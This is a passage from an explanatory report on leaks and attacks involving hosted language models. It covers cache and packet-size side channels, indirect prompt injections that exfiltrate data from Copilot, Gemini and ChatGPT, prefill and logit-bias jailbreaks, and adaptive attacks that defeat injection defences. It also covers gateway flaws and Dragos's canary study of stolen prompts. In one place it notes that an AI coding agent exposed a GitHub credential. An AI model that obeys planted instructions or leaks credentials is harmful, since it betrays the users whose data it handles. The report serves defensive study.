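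The OpenAI result is the weakest. Fahey's rule required more than half of the probes to report cached text, and 4.8% is far below that. But the prompts were random, so an unrelated customer's request should not have produced any matches. Some p-values also differ between the paper's text and its results table, though not by enough to change which tests passed the threshold.

Sun and colleagues' follow-up study suggests that the problem is common among gateways. Their basic test uses four requests. Alice sends a long random prompt, Bob sends the same prompt from another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If the API reports cached tokens for the second and third requests only, Bob has read from a cache entry that Alice created. If it reports them for the third request only, caching works but the accounts don't share a cache. Without Alice's repeat, zero cached tokens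 on Bob's first request might mean that the server had not cached anything.

In tests of five open-source gateway programs with OpenAI and Anthropic models, none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five let one customer read another's cache entries when they shared a credential. On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues tested 28 model listings that accounted for 80.5% of the eligible traffic. They found sharing between accounts on 12 of them, and those 12 carried about a third of the traffic.

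A gateway can't always solve this by getting more credentials. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not let customers buy additional organisations through its website. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace, but an organisation can have only 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more than 100 customers would have to put some of them in the same workspace. Using separate API keys from the same organisation or workspace doesn't help either, because both keys may use the same cache.

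### What separate caches cost

Giving every user a separate cache prevents one user from detecting another's prompts, but the server has to process some text more than once. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the rate of possible cache reuse was 25.5% between users and 7.1% within one user's requests. These figures give reason to doubt Gu and colleagues' expectation that separate caches would keep most of the benefit of caching because different users seldom send prompts with long matching openings.

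That study found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. It therefore proposes sharing only cached text that a classifier judges not to be sensitive. This would recover much of the lost speed, but a classifier can miss private text.

A gateway can avoid that judgement if it knows which part of the prompt is public. It can let customers share cached values for the public opening, then add a label derived from the customer's identity so that nothing after the label matches between customers. When Sun and colleagues modelled this arrangement on 5,713 recorded requests, it raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. It works only if the private part comes after the public part and every server along the route preserves the label.

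Operators who run their own models have a similar option. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the serving program vLLM has supported a field called cache_salt since version 0.9. Requests with different salts can't use each other's cached values, even if their text is identical. Fahey says OpenAI's prompt_cache_key offers less protection because it influences which server receives a request but doesn't create a separate cache. Two users with different keys could still reach the same server and share cached text.

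A provider could also delay replies to cached prompts so that they take as long as replies to uncached ones. This would still save computing power, but customers would lose the speed advantage. The delay would not help if the API also reported the number of cached tokens or charged less for them. For customers of a gateway, the simplest protection is to supply their own provider key, although they may then lose the gateway's pricing and convenience.

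### Reading answers from packet sizes

An eavesdropper on the network doesn't need to share a server with the victim. Packet sizes reveal token lengths because Transport Layer Security (TLS), the usual encryption for internet traffic, adds only a fixed amount to the length of each message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Some services sent the whole answer so far with each new token, but subtracting one packet's size from the next still revealed the new token's length. The eavesdropper does not need the encryption key, and could be on the same Wi-Fi network or work for an internet provider or government.

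Many different sentences can have the same token lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence missing two nouns, one of four letters and one of five. English has at least 880 candidates for the first and 905 for the second, so there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete the sentence.

The researchers trained one language model to infer the most plausible first sentence of an answer from its token lengths, and another to infer each later sentence using the previous reconstructed sentence as well. They trained both models on sample answers from the assistant they were attacking, because chat assistants often repeat the same phrases. The method accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%.

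Weiss and colleagues demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and listed services from Anthropic, Cloudflare and others as vulnerable. The attack recovers the answer rather than the prompt, but an answer often restates the question. Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each message. These results describe the services as they were in early 2024, before several providers changed how they send answers.

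### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

Sending several tokens in one packet hides their individual lengths, but the pattern of packet sizes and delays can still reveal a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 models from several providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each model every version 100 times. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

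The researchers recorded the encrypted replies and trained three types of classifier to identify the money-laundering questions. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test the classifiers on unseen wordings. An attacker would similarly have to choose a topic and collect examples from the same model.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Each classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two and has a maximum of 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. Packet sizes were usually much more useful than timing.

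A real eavesdropper would have to find a few relevant conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well an attack would work if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about the target topic. They projected that, for 17 models, an attacker could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

These projections are much less certain than the test scores. For OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm would explain the whole drop if the test set contained a fifth of the Quora questions, or about 2,343. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 4.3 false alarms for every 0.5 correct detections:

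0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10.5%

"100% precision" seems to mean that the classifier wrongly flagged none of a few thousand ordinary conversations, which is too small a sample to establish how many it would wrongly flag in 10,000. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, also warns that the volume and diversity of the data limit these estimates. But the attack might improve with more training data or with several conversations from the same person.

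Speculative decoding, which some servers use, can also leak information. A faster method proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them. The number accepted at each step depends on the text, so it creates a pattern in the traffic. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study that used such patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, a much easier task than recovering an unknown prompt. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four forms of speculative decoding at a low temperature setting.

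### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both highly vulnerable and unusually resistant to the fixes.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
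| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Usually two to three times as much traffic |

Even a score of 92.9% can correspond to a weak attack when the target topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure service without added padding. But if the attacker tried to find a tenth of the target conversations, only a projected 2.3% of the conversations flagged would be on the target topic. This helps explain why Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its padded service. A better classifier could change that assessment, since random padding leaves the timing of the packets unchanged.

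In the researchers' simulations, grouping tokens worked better for most of the other models, and groups of five removed most of the risk. But the right group size depends on the service. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and remained highly vulnerable, whereas two Gemini 1.5 models sent about 55 and were much harder to attack. Larger groups make the user wait longer for each piece of text. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would offer stronger protection but use more bandwidth and slow the replies.

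The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral uses a similar field. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several did not respond.

Users of an unprotected service can turn off streaming, where the service allows it, so that the answer arrives all at once. They then have to wait for it, and its total size may still hint at its content. Microsoft also suggests using a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide from someone on the same Wi-Fi network which service the user is contacting. The VPN operator can still observe the traffic.

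## How can planted text or request settings change an output or send it elsewhere?

A model's answer depends on all the text in its prompt and on the settings sent with it. Someone who controls a web page, e-mail or file that the model reads may therefore be able to change the answer or get private data sent to a stranger. The developer whose program sends the request, known as the caller, can change the answer more directly, for example by writing its first words. This is an ordinary feature in the caller's own session, but a vulnerability if an application lets an outsider do it.

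### Instructions planted in a document

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an application will later retrieve. A user triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question, and the model may treat the planted text as part of the request.

Sometimes the planted text only changes the answer. PoisonedRAG describes an attack that adds five documents per targeted question to a knowledge base of millions and succeeds about 90% of the time. Five can be enough because the application retrieves only the few passages that best match the question. Another attack, OverThink, leaves the answer unchanged but plants decoy problems that the model works through in its hidden reasoning. In one test this slowed the model by up to 46 times, and whoever pays for the request also pays for the extra tokens.

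### What has to be in place for data to escape

An attacker can use planted text to steal data only if the application has access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison (2025), a co-creator of the web framework Django, calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The recruitment firm's assistant would meet all three conditions if it could read the firm's files, received CVs from strangers and could send e-mail. Removing any one condition would prevent the theft.

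Stolen data often leaves through a feature that wasn't designed for sending messages, such as image display. Many chat applications display an image by fetching it from the web address in the model's answer. If planted text gets the model to write private data into an address on the attacker's server, the user's browser sends the data there as soon as the answer appears.

A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their e-mails and files. A phishing e-mail made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

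Attackers can also use a model's tools to send data out. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used a hidden instruction in an e-mail to make the model visit a web address containing data from the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's monitoring systems.

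Data can also escape without a request to an unfamiliar server. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gave a harmless reply. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read that event. The attack no longer works.

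An upload could have a similar effect. The planted text could supply a key to the attacker's own account on a storage service that the application already uses. The file would then go to a permitted address but end up in the attacker's account, and a rule that checks only the address would not catch this.

### EchoLeak from entry to exit

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one e-mail. They called it EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack through Microsoft's defences:

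1. The attacker's e-mail contained instructions worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections, but it missed this one.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about their work. Copilot retrieved the e-mail together with internal documents, so the attacker's text and the company's data were now in the same prompt.
3. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
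4. The address was that of an image, so the employee's application tried to load it immediately. A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load material from, would have blocked the attacker's server. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, and this service passed the data on.

The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot retrieved the e-mail. Researchers call it a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the e-mail or click anything.

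Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, a fix was ready in April, but Microsoft's engineers then found further vulnerabilities. Their early attempts to block individual routes had failed.

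Researchers only demonstrated the EchoLeak attack, and Microsoft knew of no customer who had suffered it. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate a little when they call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production system. The 2024 Copilot flaw had also exposed data, though only after a click. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

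### Two cases from late 2026

Similar attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot still worked more than a year later, so the EchoLeak fix evidently did not remove the underlying weakness. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes three attacks that each began with an e-mail and sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks.

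In the other case, a developer reported in December that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages requested the computer's login name and public internet address, as well as the agent's own instructions and the tools it could use. The developer's cloud queries needed none of this information.

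Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It also said it would stop returning countermeasures as prompts. But the developer could reproduce the message with a single request, which the company's explanation doesn't account for. He did not supply any of the data, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did.

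The developer had checked that the connection had a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's address. A certificate can show who sent a message but not whether an agent should obey it, so developers have to treat even a trusted supplier's error messages as untrusted text.

### How callers shape their own outputs

Prefilling means supplying the beginning of the model's answer. The model continues from there as if it had written those words itself. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended this for skipping introductions and enforcing formats such as JSON, which other programs can read. Prefilling can also determine the substance of an answer. If the prefilled opening of a CV assessment recommends the candidate, the model will probably justify the recommendation.

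Callers can also invent earlier turns of a conversation. Developers do this to show the model examples of good answers, but an invented turn can also make it look as if the model has already agreed to something. Zhou and colleagues describe a jailbreak that fills the prompt with hundreds of fabricated dialogues.

Logit bias, which attackers have used to extract model weights, changes the probability of chosen tokens. Adding a bias *B* to one token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(*B*):

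*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = exp(*B*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the token's probabilities before and after the change. A bias of 10 raises a token's probability from 0.1% to about 96%.

A forced format goes further by blocking every token that would break a set pattern. If the recruitment firm requires a score from 1 to 5, the model can't reply that the CV is unreadable. If "interview" is the only permitted recommendation, the model must recommend an interview regardless of what the CV contains.

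A caller who uses these features to force a strange answer in their own session crosses no trust boundary and deceives nobody else, because they receive the output and could edit it afterwards anyway. The features can still help someone break the provider's content policy. Zhou and colleagues report that jailbreaks combining prompt templates, random search and features such as prefilling succeeded almost every time on many models with safety training.

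### When an outsider can fill in the request

Suppose the recruitment firm adds a chat assistant for applicants. To save storage, its website keeps each conversation in the applicant's browser and sends the model whatever the browser returns. An applicant could insert an earlier turn in which the assistant approved them, and the firm's server would pass it on as genuine. To prevent this, the server should store the transcript, accept only the applicant's new message, and set the format and other options without input from the browser. A gateway could also tamper with requests in the same way, and a replayed reasoning block can carry hidden instructions into another person's session.

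In 2026, the security company Varonis described three flaws that let an outsider write the user's message in a Microsoft Copilot product. To exploit each one, the attacker sent the victim a link that contained the message and led to a genuine Microsoft site.

The January flaw, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so repeating an action could bypass it. Later instructions came from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would ask for.

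In June, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search. It could expose e-mails, calendar details and files after one click, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). TechRadar reports that the data left through Bing, bypassing the content security policy much as EchoLeak had through Teams. Microsoft confirmed the flaw by assigning it the identifier CVE-2026-42824.

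Copilot normally ran a message from a link only after the user confirmed it. In the August CoSnitch flaw, an undocumented setting in the link made the message run as soon as the page loaded. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso* reports that the researchers learned of this setting by repeatedly questioning Copilot about itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August.

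These attacks are harder to counter through training than a planted e-mail. The attacker's instructions arrive as the user's message, so a model that correctly prioritizes that message will prioritize those instructions. The application has to distinguish a message the user typed from one that a link supplied.

### Why Claude no longer accepts prefilled answers

Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from Claude 4.6 and later models, so requests that end with text in the assistant's turn now produce an error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a framework used to build agents, describes the same restriction on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic directs developers to use structured outputs, which enforce a format, or instructions in the system prompt instead.

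Agno's notes do not give Anthropic's reason. Prefilling may have become less useful, since structured outputs do much of what the older guide recommended it for. Security is another plausible reason, since jailbreaks that use prefilling have been successful.

When a conversation ends with an assistant message, Agno's software now adds a user message after it, and Claude accepts the request. The model then starts a new answer instead of continuing the assistant message. Callers can still invent earlier turns, and their text stays in the transcript.

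### Blocking the way out

An application can prevent data theft by closing its outward channels, even if the model follows the planted text. Amazon, for example, stopped its assistant Q for Business from displaying links after researchers found that data could leave through them. For this protection to work, the developer has to find every channel.

OpenAI has had to fix several flaws that let data leave ChatGPT. On 20 February 2026 it fixed one that worked through domain-name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*. In June it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outbound requests. The security company Check Point then found that a pop-up window could bypass those limits if it was opened from a web page preview inside a conversation,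 according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed this on 18 September.

Both flaws were in the software around the model, where engineers can fix them permanently. But closing the channels that send data out can't stop planted text from changing an answer. The applicant who hides a line in a CV doesn't need such a channel, because the recruiter receives the altered recommendation in the normal way.

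### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Providers can train models to rank instructions by their source. They can also put special markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore any instructions between the markers. Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that try to detect an injection before the main model processes the text.

Many developers have tested these defences against a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can revise the text after each failure, and then succeeds much more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to half the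 time against adaptive ones.

Two earlier studies found larger failures. Zhou and colleagues report that one team bypassed all eight injection defences it tested, with attack success rates above 50%. Another team bypassed all twelve jailbreak and injection defences it tested, mostly with success rates above 90%. The developers of most of those twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

The newest models are harder to attack, but they still fail against a capable and persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested seven models on 100 invented tasks. In one task, the user asks to book a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make the model record someone's blood pressure instead. An attack counted as successful only if the model used the tool the attacker intended, with almost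 exactly the intended values.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per task in total. This table shows the share of tasks on which every attempt failed when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

| Model under attack | No success in 150 attempts | No success in up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
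| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When the attacking agents ran on one of the three Flash models instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 attempts on every task, so a test that used only those attackers would have found no weakness. That result may become outdated when a more capable attacking model appears, even if the defended model hasn't changed.

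The figures don't measure how often a real theft would succeed. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and chose mostly harmless goals, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to send out passwords. The attacking agents also received a score after every attempt. An attacker who e-mails a stranger usually gets no such feedback, but could practise on their own account first.

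In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues kept the outside defences on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 attempts allowed, they succeeded on six of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash. That success rate is far lower than in the main experiment, but the tasks, the attacker and the number of attempts also differed, so we can't attribute the difference to the defences.

In at least one narrow test, filtering a model's answers prevented leaks better than relying on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, all trying to make a model reveal planted secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

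Those attacks were not independent, since each built on earlier failures. If they had been, zero leaks would imply a success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. The task also suits a filter, because a developer who plants a secret knows exactly what to look for. A rule that recognises every sensitive sentence in an inbox would be much harder to write, and checking the answer does not stop data from leaving through a tool call.

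### Keeping commands apart from untrusted data

Some designs assume that planted text will fool any model that reads it. One of them, CaMeL, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second processes the untrusted text but cannot choose tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a recruiter asks the system to summarise a CV and e-mail the summary to the hiring manager. The first model writes a program with three steps: open the CV, have the second model summarise it, and send the summary to the manager. A hidden line in the CV can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program was complete before either model received the CV. But the line may still affect the summary, so the manager could receive a misleading one even when the system works as designed.

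Another design, Progent, checks every tool call against a list of permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's own developers measured success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks. Those attacks targeted an optional component, a model that can widen the permissions after reading a tool's results. This component makes the system more flexible, but it also lets untrusted text influence the rules. A fixed list would avoid the problem but would block some legitimate tasks that its author did not foresee.

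RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the results, so a limited number of poisoned passages cannot change the final answer. This could protect a knowledge base in which most documents are sound. It would not help the recruiter with a single CV, since the applicant wrote all of it.

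## How do gateways and resellers expose or divert outputs?

A gateway or reseller handles every prompt and answer in readable form, so it can copy, change or misdirect them even when the provider's own service is secure. In 2026, researchers found flaws that let ordinary users take over a popular gateway, traced stolen prompts to hosting companies and resellers, and caught some relays altering answers or substituting models.

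### Why encryption does not hide the text from a gateway

TLS encryption protects one connection at a time. If the recruitment firm uses a gateway, one connection runs from the firm to the gateway and another from the gateway to the provider. The gateway decrypts each request from the firm and encrypts it again before sending it to the provider.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The gateway checks the customer's credentials, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then relays the answer and records the number of tokens. The gateway therefore has the prompt, the answer and all tool inputs and outputs in plain text while it handles the request. This is how such a relay normally works, and every further reseller in the chain has the same access.

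To reach any API, the firm's program needs an address and a key. TLS confirms that the program has reached the address in its settings, but not that the address is the right one. Anyone who can change the address can receive the firm's prompts and key, and write the answers the program gets back.

Coding tools may be particularly exposed because some read settings from files in the project folder. If such a file can set the API address and the tool applies it before the developer agrees to trust the project, just opening a stranger's project could send the developer's key to that stranger.

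Developers also choose untrustworthy addresses themselves. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a researcher who put a decoy model API on the internet. Other people's scanners found it, labelled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of "free" services. A real coding agent then connected and sent its conversation history, a list of files and a description of every tool it could run on the developer's computer. The researcher triggered none of the tools, but a hostile operator could have tried.

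### Two flaws in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies run themselves. It stores a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and has about 97 million downloads a month, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM.

| Flaw | Access needed | What the attacker could do | Fixed in version |
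|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account on the gateway, even read-only | Read files on the server, take over an administrator's account, run code | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any valid gateway key | Send the gateway's requests, with the provider's key attached, to another server | 1.83.9 |

The first flaw was a missing permission check. A function that changes the gateway's configuration checked that the caller had an account, but not that the caller was an administrator. The fix restricts the function to administrators, according to the advisory in OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software.

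The second flaw also involved a changed address, this time on the server. A user could tell LiteLLM where to send a request, and LiteLLM did not check the destination. The gateway added the provider's key to the outgoing request, so the user did not need to know it. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* points out that a thief could then use the company's account at the company's expense.

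Many articles give LiteLLM 1.83.9 as the fix for both flaws because it is the first version without either. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* dates that version to 17 April, so anyone who updated regularly had the fixes six months before Check Point published the details.

An attacker needed an account to use either flaw, but this is not always much protection. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, which let any user run commands on the gateway's server. Researchers at Horizon3.ai showed that a bug in a library LiteLLM depends on could remove the need for an account, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). It is not known whether the attackers also used this bug.

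Gateways can also expose secrets through their logs. On 21 October, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM believes the attackers had first broken into one of its own gateways and found its engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs. LiteLLM had observed that Claude Code sometimes includes such a token in a response, and a gateway that logs full responses stores the token with them.

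### What Dragos planted and who used it

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, which are planted strings or credentials whose use shows that someone has seen them. The canaries included unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts.

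Moore sent each secret only once, to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If someone used a key, the team could look up which request it came from.

The clearest evidence of theft concerns three companies that host models, described in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). In the largest case, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. The first attempts to use the keys came within hours. The intruders also looked for more passwords and keys and tried to create accounts. They used the stolen keys in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The earliest of the three breaches dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them.

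The planted keys were seen in use, but the explanation of how they leaked is partly inferred. Moore noticed that the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, and concluded that the attackers were copying data as it entered the host's systems. Dragos also considers it almost certain that the attackers copied real customers' requests, since the host processed those alongside the bait. That is likely, but it can't be confirmed from the planted keys.

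The canaries were in the prompts, so the experiment did not directly measure theft of answers. But every company on the route can also read the answers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an account from the anoni.net community.

### How comparing routes located a leak

A used key identifies the request that leaked, but several companies may have handled that request. Moore therefore sent the same prompt to the same model through different resellers, changing only the secret in each request. If only the secrets sent through one reseller are later used, that reseller's route is the likely source.

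Dragos traced attempts to use planted logins to sellers on a marketplace it did not name. The marketplace gives each request to the seller offering the lowest price, and a seller could read and keep customers' prompts just by turning on ordinary logging. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the logins one at a time.

A route on which nothing happens is harder to interpret, because the companies on it may have kept no copy, or someone may have read the prompts without touching the bait. It can also be hard to tell which companies a route includes. Dragos used error messages and image requests to map about 2,000 routes, and hundreds included a system it could not identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*.

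### The MiniMax case

Moore also found that one Chinese AI developer's systems had opened the links in more than half the prompts sent to its models. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds, so these settings evidently did not prevent it. Dragos's report did not name the developer, but Moore later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax.

*Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes how links sent through different providers were repeatedly opened two to three days later from a connection in Singapore. This happened only when a provider forwarded the request to MiniMax's cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines. This suggests that the source was MiniMax's service rather than the model or the providers that resold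 it.

In a notice of 24 November, MiniMax said its security system had extracted and stored links from some forwarded requests, and had automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the links and had stopped the practice. In the requests it examined, it found no evidence that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that resold MiniMax's models, said this was consistent with its own findings. It had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data would not be processed in China. It has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and has told customers who used the affected models to treat any secrets they sent as exposed.

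An automated security check could explain the visits from Singapore, though two or three days is a long delay for a system meant to catch threats. It does not explain everything else Dragos observed. One link appeared weeks later in a channel on the workplace chat service Feishu, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. After the link-opening had apparently stopped on 22 October, Moore also observed attempts to download private code collections named in the prompts. It is unclear who made them or whether they obtained any code. MiniMax's statement addressed neither point, according to BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns*.

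A login attempt with a planted credential is much harder to explain innocently than an opened link, because companies' automated systems open links for many reasons. Dragos recorded large US providers returning to links as well.

### What the hosting companies disclosed

OpenRouter, a gateway, announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and found no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the providers. All three companies published accounts of incidents, but this doesn't establish that they were the ones removed.

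ENTER.CO summarises the companies' accounts of three different failures. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a GitHub credential, which let someone download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server handling requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita said it had misrouted some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API between 28 May and 11 November.

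### What a zero-data-retention promise covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a company does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, but it must still have the text in readable form while the model processes it. An attacker already inside the company's systems can copy the text then. In two of the three breaches Dragos found, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag.

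A privacy promise may also bind only the company that made it. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". OpenRouter's privacy policy, in a clause reproduced by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, disclaims OpenRouter's responsibility for how connected models handle inputs and outputs.

Some zero data retention (ZDR) promises exclude particular features. The cloud company DigitalOcean tells customers that ZDR does not cover files uploaded through its Files API, because they stay on the server until the customer deletes them. A firm could send its prompts under ZDR while the CVs it uploaded remained in storage.

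After Dragos's report, OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. It removed some only as a precaution, so not all 125 had proven leaks. OpenRouter plans to adapt Dragos's method for regular testing and will restore an endpoint's status once it passes. Regular testing would give customers better evidence than a written policy alone, although canaries can reveal a copy only if somebody uses it.

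### Relays that alter tool calls

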